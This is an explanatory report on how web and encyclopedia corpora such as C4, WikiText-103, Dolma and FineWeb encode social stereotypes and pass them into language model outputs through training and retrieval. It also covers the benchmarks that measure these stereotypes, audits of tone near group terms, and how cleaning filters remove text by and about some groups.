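# Stereotypes in web and encyclopedia text corpora such as C4 and WikiText-103, and how they reach language model outputs

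## Web text, encyclopedia text and the two ways a model uses them

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. It learns to do this from a corpus, a large collection of text, and the biggest corpora consist mostly of web pages. Much of this text is about people, such as nurses, immigrants, Catholics and the old, and some of the statistical patterns in how it describes them match familiar stereotypes. A model can repeat these patterns in its answers because it was trained on the text, or because a search system added the text to its input.

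Researchers have long used C4 and WikiText-103 as standard English corpora for this kind of work. C4 is text from the open web that software cleaned, and WikiText-103 is a small set of Wikipedia articles that human editors had already vetted.

### The two corpora

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues at Google built C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, for their 2019 paper *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. The paper studies transfer learning, in which a model first trains on a large amount of unlabeled text and then adapts to a task such as translation or summarization. The researchers wanted to measure how the quality, character and size of the unlabeled text affect the result, and they found earlier collections too lightly filtered, too narrow or not public. They started with the April 2019 text from Common Crawl, a public archive of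 web pages that at the time yielded about 20 terabytes of text a month, most of it menus, error messages, gibberish and duplicates. Automatic filters kept English pages made of full sentences and dropped any page with a word from a list of obscene terms, leaving about 750 gigabytes.

The Google team released C4 with little description of its contents. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) provided some of the first. It counted 365 million documents, each the text of one web address, and 156 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google Patents contributes more text than any other website. News sites and Wikipedia also rank near the top, so C4 and WikiText-103 both contain Wikipedia text.

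WikiText-103 is three years older than C4 and was built to test language models. The usual test in 2016 was the Penn Treebank, which had under a million words of training text, all in lower case, with no punctuation and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A much larger alternative had its sentences in random order, so models couldn't use it to learn that a name refers back to a person mentioned two paragraphs earlier. For *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) wanted long, connected text with many rare words, so they took whole articles from Wikipedia. They chose only articles that met the site's criteria for Good (23,805 articles) or Featured (4,790), labels for writing that reviewers consider accurate, broad, neutral and stable. They set aside 120 articles for validation and testing, which left 28,475 for training, with 103,227,021 tokens.

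Merity and colleagues made two choices that matter for how WikiText-103 portrays people. They selected articles using ratings that cover how an article reads, not who gets one. They also replaced every word that occurred fewer than three times with a placeholder, so a surname that appears only once or twice in the collection is missing.

C4 has about 1,500 times as many tokens as WikiText-103, but its documents are much shorter, averaging roughly 430 tokens compared with about 3,600 for a WikiText-103 article. Token counts depend on the software that splits the text, which is probably why other researchers put C4 at 172 or 175 billion tokens.

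### How far people still use them

Both corpora are small by current standards. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) called C4 "limited in scale" and released a corpus of about 3 trillion tokens. About 80% of it comes from Common Crawl, and the rest comes from code, Reddit, scientific papers, books and encyclopedias. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) released 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, along with FineWeb-Edu, a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier had rated as educational. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) places C4 at the start of this line of web corpora.

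| Corpus | Source | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (2016) | Good and Featured Wikipedia articles | 103 million |
| C4 (2019) | one Common Crawl snapshot | 156 billion |
| Dolma (2024) | 25 Common Crawl snapshots plus five other kinds of source | 3 trillion |
| FineWeb (2024) | 96 Common Crawl snapshots | 15 trillion |

Open models and much research now use the newer corpora as training text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model trained first on a 6-trillion-token successor to Dolma, with 76.1% of the tokens from Common Crawl. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses a sample of FineWeb-Edu.

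Researchers still often train small models on C4 to compare training methods without using much compute. *OmniOpt* (2026) screened 24 optimizers this way, and *AdamPM* (2026) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. C4 also serves as calibration text, a small sample that engineers run through a trained model to decide which parts to remove or compress. *Frequency Matters* (2026) lists it among the general datasets commonly used for compression, and *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) needed no more than 256 passages of it to prune two models. WikiText-103 is still used in similar ways. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) calls it a widely used benchmark, and *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) trained models of about 70 million parameters on it from scratch.

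So a finding about C4 rarely describes the full training data of a leading model today. Companies seldom disclose that data, as Soldaini and colleagues complained. The case for studying C4 anyway is that it is open to inspection and its successors draw on the same archive. They also borrowed some of its cleaning rules. Penedo and colleagues adopted most of C4's line and page filters for FineWeb, and Soldaini and colleagues kept one of them for Dolma.

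### Training: the text changes the model

Take the sentence "The nurse said she would be back in an hour," and suppose it sits on a web page in C4.

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives text such as "The nurse said" and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gives "she" 0.5 and "he" 0.3, and the next token in the text is "she." The training procedure computes a score, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, which is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. It then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to lower this score. This makes "she" slightly more probable after "The nurse said." Because the model uses the same weights for every other sentence, "she" may also become more probable after "The midwife said."

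One sentence does almost nothing on its own; the effect comes from the tally over many. Suppose "she" follows in a share $q$ of such sentences and "he" in the rest. A model that gives "she" the probability $p$ has an average score of

$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. If nine nurses in ten are "she" in the corpus, pretraining pushes the model toward a probability of 0.9. Nothing in this procedure separates a regularity of grammar from a regularity about women.

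A model's output also depends on how the system chooses from the model's probabilities. If the model has correctly learned that nine in ten nurses in its corpus are called "she", a system that always picks the most probable token will still write "she" every time. Developers also train the model further after pretraining, to make it follow instructions and match people's preferences. These later stages are called post-training, and a model that has not been through them is called a base model. Post-training can change what a user sees without any change to the corpus.

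### Retrieval: the text enters the prompt

After the model is trained, a user might ask a company's assistant to describe a typical shift on a hospital ward. Many such systems retrieve text before they answer, which is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A component called the retriever searches a collection of documents, finds the page with the nurse sentence, and adds it to the prompt with the user's question. The language model, called the generator here, then writes an answer using both.

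Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $x$ the question, $d$ the retrieved document and $y$ the answer. Training changes $\theta$ in $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, while retrieval has the model compute $p_\theta(y \mid d, x)$ with the same $\theta$. If the next user's question retrieves a different document, the retrieved text about the nurse doesn't affect the answer.

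A page is one of hundreds of millions in training, but in retrieval it may be one of five in the prompt, and it alone can determine the wording of the answer. If an operator deletes a bad page from a searchable collection, the retriever can no longer return it, but deleting the page from a training corpus does not change a model that has already trained on it.

The two routes can also combine. If the retrieved page mentions "the nurse" but never uses a pronoun, the generator has to supply one, and it will take "she" from its weights. An answer based on retrieved text can therefore contain an association that isn't in the text.

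### Co-occurrence, group association, stereotype

Co-occurrence, the simplest of the three, means that two words appear in the same sentence, paragraph or document, as "nurse" and "she" do in the example. Dodge and colleagues used co-occurrence within paragraphs when they counted the positive and negative words near "Jewish" and near "Arab" in C4.

A group association is a statistical link, in text or in a model, between a social group and a trait, role or tone. A raw count of how often words appear together means little without a baseline, because common words appear with everything. In a hypothetical corpus, 900 of every 1,000 pronouns referring to nurses are "she," compared with 400 of every 1,000 across all occupations. "She" is therefore 2.25 times as frequent for nurses as for workers in general, and that ratio is one way to state the association.

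A stereotype is a widely held, oversimplified belief about the members of a social group. Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021) point out in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* that the belief may be flattering. "All women are nurturing" sounds like praise, but it prescribes a role to women who may not want it or have a talent for it. According to the psychological theory they use, stereotypes vary in warmth and competence, and many are high on one and low on the other. A simple count of positive and negative words can miss this mixture.

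A corpus can contain a stereotype that none of its sentences states. "The nurse said she would be back in an hour" expresses no belief about nurses, but a hundred thousand sentences like it create an association between nurses and women. A model that learns this association may treat an unnamed nurse as a woman.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

A corpus that contains nothing hostile can still leave a group out. If it hardly mentions male nurses, or if a filter has removed the pages where gay men write about their lives, a model trained on it has little to learn from. Dodge and colleagues treat such exclusion as a different harm from an unfavorable portrayal, and warn that models will work badly on text by and about the people left out.

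A corpus can contain plenty of text about a group in which the words around the group's name are disproportionately about crime, illness or failure. Adding more text of the same kind would not make the tone less negative.

Text can tie a group to a role without using any negative words. Sentences like "The secretary brought her boss his coffee", repeated often enough, link women with assisting and men with being assisted, but a check for hostile or toxic language will not flag them.

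Finally, text can accurately reflect an unequal world. Most nurses are women, and a corpus in which most nurses are "she" may closely match employment statistics. Telling an accurate imbalance from an exaggerated one requires comparing the corpus with outside figures. Even an accurate imbalance doesn't justify assuming that a particular nurse is a woman, and a model that calls every nurse "she" is wrong about every man in the profession.

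### Asserting a stereotype and quoting one

Compare two sentences:

- Only women make good nurses.
- The notion that only women make good nurses has kept men out of a profession that needs them.

The writer of the first sentence asserts a stereotype, and the writer of the second reports it in order to reject it. Both sentences put "women" next to "good nurses," so a program that counts which words appear together scores them alike. The same problem arises with encyclopedia articles on prejudice, court reports, histories of segregation, and counter-speech (answering abusive posts with argument and facts), because such writing often has to repeat the claim it opposes.

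The difference between asserting a stereotype and rebutting it matters in both training and retrieval. Deleting every passage that contains a stereotype from a training corpus also deletes the rebuttals, which leaves less evidence in the training data that anyone disputes the belief. In retrieval, a search about women and nursing may well return either a sentence that asserts a stereotype or one that rejects it. If the system cuts documents into short passages, it can separate a quoted claim from the words that reject it.

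### The tests

Most of the evidence on models comes from a handful of standard tests. These measure a model's behavior, so a bad score doesn't by itself show which training text caused it. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the tests into those that compare nearly identical sentences and those that have the model complete a text or answer a question.

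- StereoSet offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated word for a blank; Fraser and colleagues illustrate it with "Women are known for being overly ___," where the choices include "emotional" and "rational."
- CrowS-Pairs checks which of two sentences a model finds more probable when they differ only in the group, as in Zhang and colleagues' illustration "The Black man was aggressive" beside "The White man was aggressive."
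- WinoBias tests whether occupational stereotypes sway a model's reading of a pronoun; Zhang and colleagues give "The doctor asked the nurse to help her" and the same sentence with "him."
- BBQ asks questions about short scenes, for example (an invented item in its format) "A man and a woman were talking outside the clinic. Who was the nurse?" In this ambiguous version the right answer is that one cannot tell, while the disambiguated version adds that the man had just come off a shift on the ward, which makes him the right answer.
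- HolisticBias fills sentence templates with a long list of identity terms, producing prompts along the lines of "I'm a deaf grandmother," so that researchers can compare a model's reactions across many groups.

In tests that use the term, an anti-stereotype is whatever the test defines as the reverse of the stereotype. Fraser and colleagues ask whether the cold-hearted career woman is any less harmful a picture of women than its reverse, the nurturing housewife. A model that prefers the anti-stereotype may just have replaced one oversimplified belief with another.

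## What C4 and later web corpora say about social groups

How a corpus describes a group depends partly on who wrote the text. A Lagos newspaper and a London tabloid will describe Nigerians differently. C4 doesn't record authors, but it keeps each page's web address, which Dodge and colleagues used to estimate where the text came from and how old it was. They then measured how C4 describes two ethnic groups. Their work is still a standard reference on the corpus, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, relies on it to describe what C4 contains.

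### The websites behind C4

The 25 websites that supply the most text to C4 include Google Patents, Wikipedia, the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, Al Jazeera, several publishers of scientific papers, the document-sharing site Scribd and a stock-advice site. US military websites add about 34 million tokens. Most of the roughly 90,000 patents are American, but a little over a tenth come from patent offices that require a language other than English, such as Japan's and China's, so much of the text in those patents is probably machine-translated. Google Patents is C4's largest source, but patents rarely discuss social groups, so they probably matter less to how C4 portrays those groups than news and Wikipedia do.

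No site dominates, though. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, compared ten corpora and found that the New York Times supplies more C4 pages than any other site, yet accounts for under 0.05% of them. Any 25 sites together therefore make up less than 1.25% of the pages. When The Washington Post analyzed C4 in 2023, it counted about 15 million websites. (Dodge and colleagues write in their introduction that C4 comes from more than 365 million "domains," but their own table gives 365 million as the number of documents. The newspaper's count implies about 24 pages per website.)

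Dodge and colleagues estimated the age of C4's pages by taking a million of its addresses and looking up when the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, first recorded each one. By that measure, 92% of the text dates from 2011 to 2019. The dates are rough because the Archive had only about 65% of C4's addresses and sometimes records a page months after it appears. Still, most of what C4 contains about Muslims, migrants or gay people was written in the 2010s, and none of it is later than April 2019.

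### Where the writers live

Dodge and colleagues also located the servers for 175,000 sampled pages. The United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. India hosted 3.4% as many as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03% (about 27 pages), although all four have tens of millions of English speakers. Elazar and colleagues repeated the check on 100,000 web addresses from each of five corpora and again found most pages on American servers, with much of the rest in other English-speaking countries.

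A server's location is weak evidence of who wrote a page. A newspaper in Lagos may rent space in a Virginia data center, and large sites keep copies around the world so that each reader loads a nearby one. Some of the missing Nigerian pages may well be in C4, counted as American, but the number is unknown.

Other clues to a page's origin are not much better. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a region to all 30.9 billion pages of FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, from their web addresses alone. Using country endings such as .ng, language codes in the address and a table of known sites, they could label only 25.6% of the pages. Even in samples of the labels they trusted most, only 21.9% matched the server's country and 41.4% matched the region declared in the page's code. The largest group of labeled pages was British English, at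 1.33 billion, possibly because British sites often use .uk, while American sites mostly use .com, which doesn't indicate a country.

Al Ghussin and colleagues also studied the pages' topics. For each of 5,954 combinations of language and region, they sampled up to 10,000 pages, used software to group them by topic, and assigned the topics to 14 cultural categories, such as knowledge, values and artifacts. English pages linked to India had a clearly different mix of categories from those linked to the United States. The distance between the two mixes was 0.071, while two random halves of a single region's pages were almost always within 0.002 of each other.

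The categories are unreliable. Two people who labeled the same 100 topics had an agreement score of only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the automatic labels matched their agreed answer for just 22.4% of topics. In about a third of the combinations, more than half the pages came from one website, so a "region" can mostly reflect a single portal. The resource roughly shows which places and subjects the web covers, but it doesn't measure how the pages describe anyone.

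Spelling is a clue in the text itself. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, some differing in spelling ("color" and "colour") and some in vocabulary ("elevator" and "lift" would be such a pair). For each pair they computed the American share,

$$P_{\text{American}} = \frac{f_{\text{American}}}{f_{\text{American}} + f_{\text{British}}},$$

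where $f$ is the number of times the form occurs in the corpus. A corpus with 75 instances of "color" and 25 of "colour" scores 0.75 on that pair. They then combined the pairs for each of six corpora. In C4 the American share was 75% for spelling and 67% for vocabulary. In a 2024 copy of Wikipedia, which is far larger than WikiText-103, it was 73% and 61%. The other four corpora, including a sample of Dolma, also leaned American.

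A word list misses differences in grammar and phrasing, so Nayeem and Rafiei added a second method that breaks a text into phrases of two to five words and compares how common each phrase is in American and British books. Phrases that are more common in American books count toward an American score, and a phrase counts more when its frequencies are more lopsided. The method correctly classified 93% of 1,500 news passages of known origin. It rated C4 as 74% American and Wikipedia as 72%, close to the spelling results.

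Nayeem and Rafiei compare C4's 75% share of American forms with an even split, which is a debatable baseline. The United States has well over half of the world's native English speakers but a minority of all English users, so C4's figure is only moderately high by the first standard and very high by the second. The method also can't distinguish British writers from Indian, Nigerian or Australian ones, because all of them mostly use British spelling. It does establish that the skew isn't an artifact of server location and that it continues after pretraining. American forms made up 76% of the matches in 21 public post-training datasets, and models asked to write in English without further instruction mostly wrote American English. The skew in C4 also means that outsiders often wrote its descriptions of Nigerians or Indians.

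### "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4

The best-known result about a social group in C4 began with a test of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built by further training T5, which Google had pretrained on C4. Dodge and colleagues used a script from an earlier bias test to generate 294,000 questions about 15 ethnicities. Each question describes two people of different ethnicities and asks something the description can't settle. In one, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman are taking classes together, and the question is which of them was a bad driver. A paired version asks about something good. UnifiedQA had to pick one of the two people each time.

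The researchers scored each ethnicity by the share of answers that favored it, meaning the model picked the person of that ethnicity for a good trait or the other person for a bad one. If the answers favored no group, every group would score 50%.

| Ethnicity in the question | How often UnifiedQA favored it |
|---|---|
| Jewish | 67.1% |
| Asian | 60.6% |
| White | 56.5% |
| Hispanic | 50.8% |
| African-American | 44.3% |
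| Latino | 43.1% |
| Black | 39.3% |
| Arab | 37.0% |
| African | 36.6% |

These are nine of the 15. "Hispanic" and "Latino" refer to mostly the same people, yet their scores differ by almost eight points, so both the label and the group affect the model's results.

Dodge and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in C4. "African" had the lowest score, but a simple text search for it also finds "African-American", and "Black" usually refers to a color. They therefore chose "Jewish" and "Arab" as the most extreme pair they could search for reliably. They collected every paragraph in which either word stood between spaces and counted the positive and negative words around it. To make their main word list, they took sentiment lexicons built from Reddit forums, averaged the scores across forums, removed openly ethnic terms and kept the 250 most positive and 250 most negative words.

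In C4, 73.2% of the 3.4 million positive or negative words near "Jewish" are positive, compared with 65.7% of the 1.2 million near "Arab".

When the count was repeated on pages from two news sites, the gap shrank from 7.5 points to 4.5 for the New York Times (74.0% against 69.5%) and almost disappeared for Al Jazeera (42.5% against 42.8%).

### What could explain the gap

Dodge and colleagues present this as evidence that a model's bias corresponds to the sentiment in its training text, but they state that they haven't shown that one causes the other. There are also several reasons to be careful about the correspondence itself.

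The comparison between C4 and UnifiedQA measured only two groups in the corpus, so the corpus and the model would rank them in the same order half the time by chance. Running the same count for all 15 ethnicities and comparing the two rankings would be a much stronger test. UnifiedQA was also trained on question-answering data after C4, and some of its preferences could have come from that data.

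The size of the gap depends heavily on the word list. The figure people usually quote, 7.5 points, comes from the Reddit-based list, which the researchers consider the most robust. The gap was 2.0 points with VADER, a widely used sentiment lexicon, and 1.4 points with a short list taken from the test questions. It is in the same direction with all three lists, which is some evidence that a difference exists.

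The most serious problem is that sentiment words track the subject of a page as well as the writer's attitude. The two news sites illustrate this well. Words near "Jewish" were 74.0% positive in the New York Times and 42.5% positive in Al Jazeera, a difference of more than 31 points for the same group. That is about four times the gap between the groups in C4 as a whole. The likeliest explanation is that Al Jazeera mentions both groups mainly in reports on war and occupation, where words like "killed" and "attack" are common whoever the writer sympathizes with. A report that Arab civilians died in an airstrike makes C4 more negative about Arabs by this measure, though it contains no stereotype at all. (The Al Jazeera figure is also imprecise, since it rests on only about 1,600 sentiment words near "Jewish".)

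The search terms also add noise. A search for "Arab" returns text about the United Arab Emirates and the Arab League as well as people, and "Jewish" appears in advertisements for dating sites, which tend to use positive language. Nobody has measured how much these two sources of noise contribute to the sentiment gap.

The association could still cause harm, because a model could plausibly learn from accurate war reporting to link Arabs with violence and then apply the link to an Arab woman in a driving class. The C4 count is decent evidence of an unequal tone that a model could pick up, but it gives little reason to think that C4's writers stereotype Arabs. To find out whether they do, people would have to read a sample of the paragraphs or use software that can identify what a sentence asserts about a group.

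### Slurs, religion and gender

Elazar and colleagues searched C4 for offensive terms and found about 158,000 occurrences of offensive terms for minorities but only 47 of other kinds. The second number is so low because C4's filter, which drops pages with obscene words, removed nearly all ordinary swearing. The 158,000 that remain are either slurs missing from the filter's list or words that also have an innocent meaning, and the count doesn't separate innocent uses from offensive ones. They amount to about one in a million tokens, compared with about 15 per million in RedPajama, a later corpus that mixes web pages with other text. Harmless terms for minorities outnumber them in C4 by more than 900 to one. If models learn stereotypes from C4, they probably don't learn them mainly from open abuse.

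They also ran a toxicity classifier over every sentence. It flagged at least one sentence in 5.75% of C4's documents and in 10.5% of a collection of academic papers. The classifier seems to react to topics such as disease and violence, since academic papers are unlikely to be abusive twice as often as the general web. A third analysis measured sentiment near terms for gender, religion and race, and found it more negative near "black" terms in every corpus they compared. The other meanings of "black" complicate that result too.

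Most of the detail on religion comes from corpora other than C4. *The Pile* (2021) describes a corpus that combines web pages with books, code and other sources, in which "radical" appears near "muslim" at a high rate and "rational" often appears near "atheist". Average sentiment was highest near "Buddhist", followed by "Hindu", "Christian" and "Atheist", and lowest near "Muslim". The results for Muslims fit the stereotype of Muslims as extremists, but the paper warns against reading too much into such counts. For example, "religious" often appears near "atheist" even though it does not describe atheists.

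In FineWeb, by contrast, the standout word for most religions was "dating". Penedo and colleagues scored the words that share a document with a group term, giving more weight to words that are frequent in those documents and rare elsewhere. "Dating" scored 0.212 with "jewish", 0.192 with "christian", 0.164 with "muslim" and 0.009 with "atheist". Dating sites publish huge numbers of near-identical pages for each religion, and these evidently outweigh FineWeb's other text about believers. A model's training data from FineWeb would also include plenty of news and argument about Islam, but this method ranks the language of dating advertisements higher.

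The gender results for FineWeb are weak, as Penedo and colleagues acknowledge. They list "police" among the words associated with "man", but its score is 0.014 for "man" and 0.012 for "woman". The differences are clearer for "woman", which goes with "dating" and "family", and for "non-binary", which appears mainly with words about gender identity, such as "trans" and "queer". Non-binary people in FineWeb seem to appear mostly in discussions of being non-binary, and seldom in text about their jobs or families.

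In FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset, dating ads are less prominent. "Man" is associated with "god" and, slightly, with "war", "great" and "king", while "woman" is associated with "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother", "children" and "family". These associations are probably what one would expect from text about history and health, as the researchers say, but they also match a traditional division of roles.

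### Imitations of African American Language

A corpus can also misrepresent a group through text that passes for the group's own speech. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. An automatic classifier found it in 0.07% of C4's documents, 0.12% of Dolma's, about 0.03% of a FineWeb sample and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu.

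Even these figures are too high. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts and found no features of African American Language in most of them. The classifier performed worst on texts it rated at least 90% likely to contain the variety, since only 23% of them did. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

When a C4 text did have such features, the readers judged 51% of the time that a native speaker probably hadn't written it. They thought most of those texts weren't written by a human, and that others came from companies imitating Black slang in their marketing. About 12% of the C4 documents the classifier had picked out shared long strings of words with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on C4 therefore has little everyday Black speech to learn from, and much of what it has is performance or imitation.

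Deas and colleagues also report that 24.5% of the judged C4 texts reinforce stereotypes. That number deserves little weight because the readers agreed on this question slightly less than expected by chance (a score of −0.021), though they agreed well on whether a native speaker had written a text (0.619). Informed readers can evidently disagree about whether the same lyrics demean anyone, which is a problem for any attempt to count stereotypes in a corpus.

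### Groups without a measurement

Coverage of social groups is patchy, as the table shows. Dolma's counts of gender words near occupations appear later, with the evidence on model outputs.

| Group | C4 | FineWeb and Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity and race | tone near "Jewish," "Arab" and race terms; African American Language | amount of African American Language |
| Religion | tone near religion terms | words near six labels (FineWeb) |
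| Gender | tone near gender terms | words near three labels (FineWeb); occupations (Dolma) |
| Age | no known audit | words near "old" and "young" (FineWeb) |
| Sexuality | how often a filter removed mentions | no known audit |
| Disability | no known audit | no known audit |
| Caste | no known audit | no known audit |

The results for age are also nearly uninformative, and don't show whether the web portrays old people as frail, wise or bad with computers. The words most associated with "old" in FineWeb include "just", "new" and "like", presumably because "old" describes cars and houses as often as people. "Young" is associated more with "women", "children" and "school".

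For sexuality, the C4 figures concern pages that the obscenity filter removed. How the remaining pages portray gay and bisexual people is unknown.

Disability and caste would be hard to study with the methods above. "Blind" also describes dates, taste tests and corners, and "lame" is mostly used to insult things like jokes. Indian writers can signal caste through a surname without naming it, so a search for "Dalit" or "Brahmin" would miss much of the relevant text. An audit would first need a reliable way to find mentions of people in these groups.

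## How cleaning filters change who appears in the text

C4 contains only a small part of the English text in its source Common Crawl snapshot. Dodge and colleagues released that text at three stages of cleaning, so readers can compare the versions to see how much the filters removed.

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, otherwise uncleaned | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After the line, length and duplicate rules | 395 million | 198 billion |
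| After the list of banned words (C4) | 365 million | 156 billion |

The line, length and duplicate rules removed about 86% of the tokens, and the list of banned words then removed about a fifth of what remained. The list removed less text, but as far as anyone has measured, its effect was much more uneven across social groups.

### The language detector

To keep only English pages, Raffel and colleagues used a program called langdetect and dropped any page it rated less than 99% likely to be English. This makes people who write English alongside another language less likely to appear in the corpus.

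In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters, including langdetect, on one page from each of 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves on a separate "about" page. They used software to identify each site's main subject and, where possible, its country and the writer's occupation. All four language detectors tended to give pages from Asia the lowest scores, even after the researchers adjusted for subject and length. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe.

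Some English text scored low because it contained names of people, products and places. Other low-scoring pages contained two languages, such as a Chinese text with its English translation. The effect on C4 is probably modest, because langdetect gave more than 90% of the pages similar scores. But Lucy and colleagues started with pages that a detector had already rated as more likely English than not, so their test misses the most heavily mixed pages.

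### Line and length rules

The next rules kept a line only if it had at least three words and ended in a period, question mark, exclamation point or closing quotation mark. They also dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with a curly bracket (usually a sign of computer code) and repeats of any three-sentence passage. These rules aren't directly about people, but they probably remove more informal writing than edited prose, because they delete forum posts written without periods, along with many captions, poems and lists.

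Nobody seems to have measured which groups these rules removed from C4. The closest evidence comes from Lucy and colleagues, who tested similar rules that DeepMind wrote for its model Gopher. Those rules check a page's length, repetition and use of common words such as "the". They removed 47% of the pages from fashion sites and 19% of those from legal sites. Regions differed much less, with 31% of pages removed for East Asia and 26% for Northern Europe. The researchers had expected organizations to lose a smaller share of pages than individuals, since organizations can pay editors, but the rules removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Rules like these seem to select much more by type of page than by type of person.

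### The list of banned words

The last filter is a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words, which its makers originally wrote to keep a search engine from suggesting them. It contains slurs and words such as "porn" and "sex". A single match anywhere deletes the whole page. (Google also built the vocabulary of its T5 model from the cleaned text, so the model has no token for "sex" and reads it as "s" followed by "ex".)

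Longer pages are more likely to contain a banned word. The list removed only 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so the average deleted page had about 1,400 tokens, over three times as many as the average page that survived. A court judgment or medical article is therefore more likely to be removed than a short advertisement with similar vocabulary.

Dodge and colleagues took a random 100,000 of the documents the list had deleted and used software to group them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Some of the remaining clusters consisted of hate speech, so not all of the other 69% was harmless, but the list clearly removed a great deal of ordinary text.

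To find out which groups lost the most, they searched for 22 kinds of identity term and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each term and removal. PMI compares how often two things happen together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For a group $g$ and removal $r$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(g, r) = \log_2 \frac{P(g, r)}{P(g)\,P(r)} = \log_2 \frac{P(r \mid g)}{P(r)}.$$

The last fraction is the removal rate for the group's pages divided by the removal rate for all pages. A PMI of 0 means the group loses pages at the average rate, and each additional point, called a bit, doubles that rate.

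Terms for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", had the highest PMI, well above terms for race and ethnicity. This is partly because an article on a topic like same-sex marriage can hardly avoid the word "sex". Pornography also uses these terms heavily, so the researchers read a random sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, and several of these were about same-sex relationships. With so few documents, either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

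Most of these pages were therefore ones the list was meant to remove. Its mistakes still affect gay people more than most groups, because pages that mention them were much more likely to contain a banned word.

The evidence on transgender people is harder to interpret. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran C4's blocklist and three other filters over sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who aren't transgender. They conclude that the blocklist disproportionately flags sentences mentioning transgender people, but the comparison leaves out every sentence that passed all four filters, so it can't show how often text about either group gets removed.

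### Which kinds of English the list removed

Dodge and colleagues also looked for differences by dialect. They classified the English on each page and didn't try to guess who wrote it. They used a classifier that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets, the tweets' locations, and US census data on race and ethnicity. It gives a text a probability for each of four varieties of English, and they labeled each page with the most probable one.

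| Label | Share of pages the list removed | Relative to the average | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 5.5 times | 2.5 |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 4.2 times | 2.1 |
| Other | 7.2% | 0.9 times | −0.1 |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 0.8 times | −0.3 |

The last two columns follow from the removal rates. The list cut 395 million documents to 365 million, or 7.6%. Dividing 42% by 7.6% gives about 5.5, and $\log_2 5.5 \approx 2.5$. (These figures don't fit together perfectly. Nearly all the pages are White-aligned, so the average should be close to 6.2%. An average of 6.3% would raise the PMI for African American English to 2.7 bits.)

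Of the documents that remained after filtering, the classifier labeled 97.8% White-aligned, 0.09% Hispanic-aligned and 0.07% African American. The blocklist explains very little of this imbalance. When Deas and colleagues repeated the count, they found 447,032 African American English documents before the blocklist filter and 280,604 after it, a loss of 37%. But even before filtering, those documents made up only about 0.11% of the pages.

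Another problem is that the classifier was trained on tweets, which are shorter and less formal than most web pages. A Black lawyer's essay on contract law will probably get the White-aligned label, so the 97.8% partly measures how much of C4 is edited prose. The errors in the other direction are worse, since the native speakers' readings showed that most of the C4 pages labeled African American contain no features of the variety.

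The 42% therefore covers a mixed set of pages. Deas and colleagues found passages from hip hop lyrics in nearly 15% of the pages before filtering with the banned-word list and in 12% afterward, which implies that about a fifth of the deleted documents contained lyrics. This part of the loss is unsurprising, since many lyrics include banned words.

Some evidence suggests that the list affected the dialect itself. Deas and colleagues used a separate program to look for 17 grammatical features of African American Language, and all of them became rarer after the list was applied. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but not after. So the 42% figure is a poor estimate of how much Black writing C4 lost, but the direction of the effect is probably right.

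### Filters that score pages

Developers filter many newer corpora with classifiers, alongside or instead of word lists. A quality classifier learns to distinguish reference texts, often Wikipedia, from random web pages, and developers then discard the pages that least resemble the reference texts. A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people labeled toxic or harmless.

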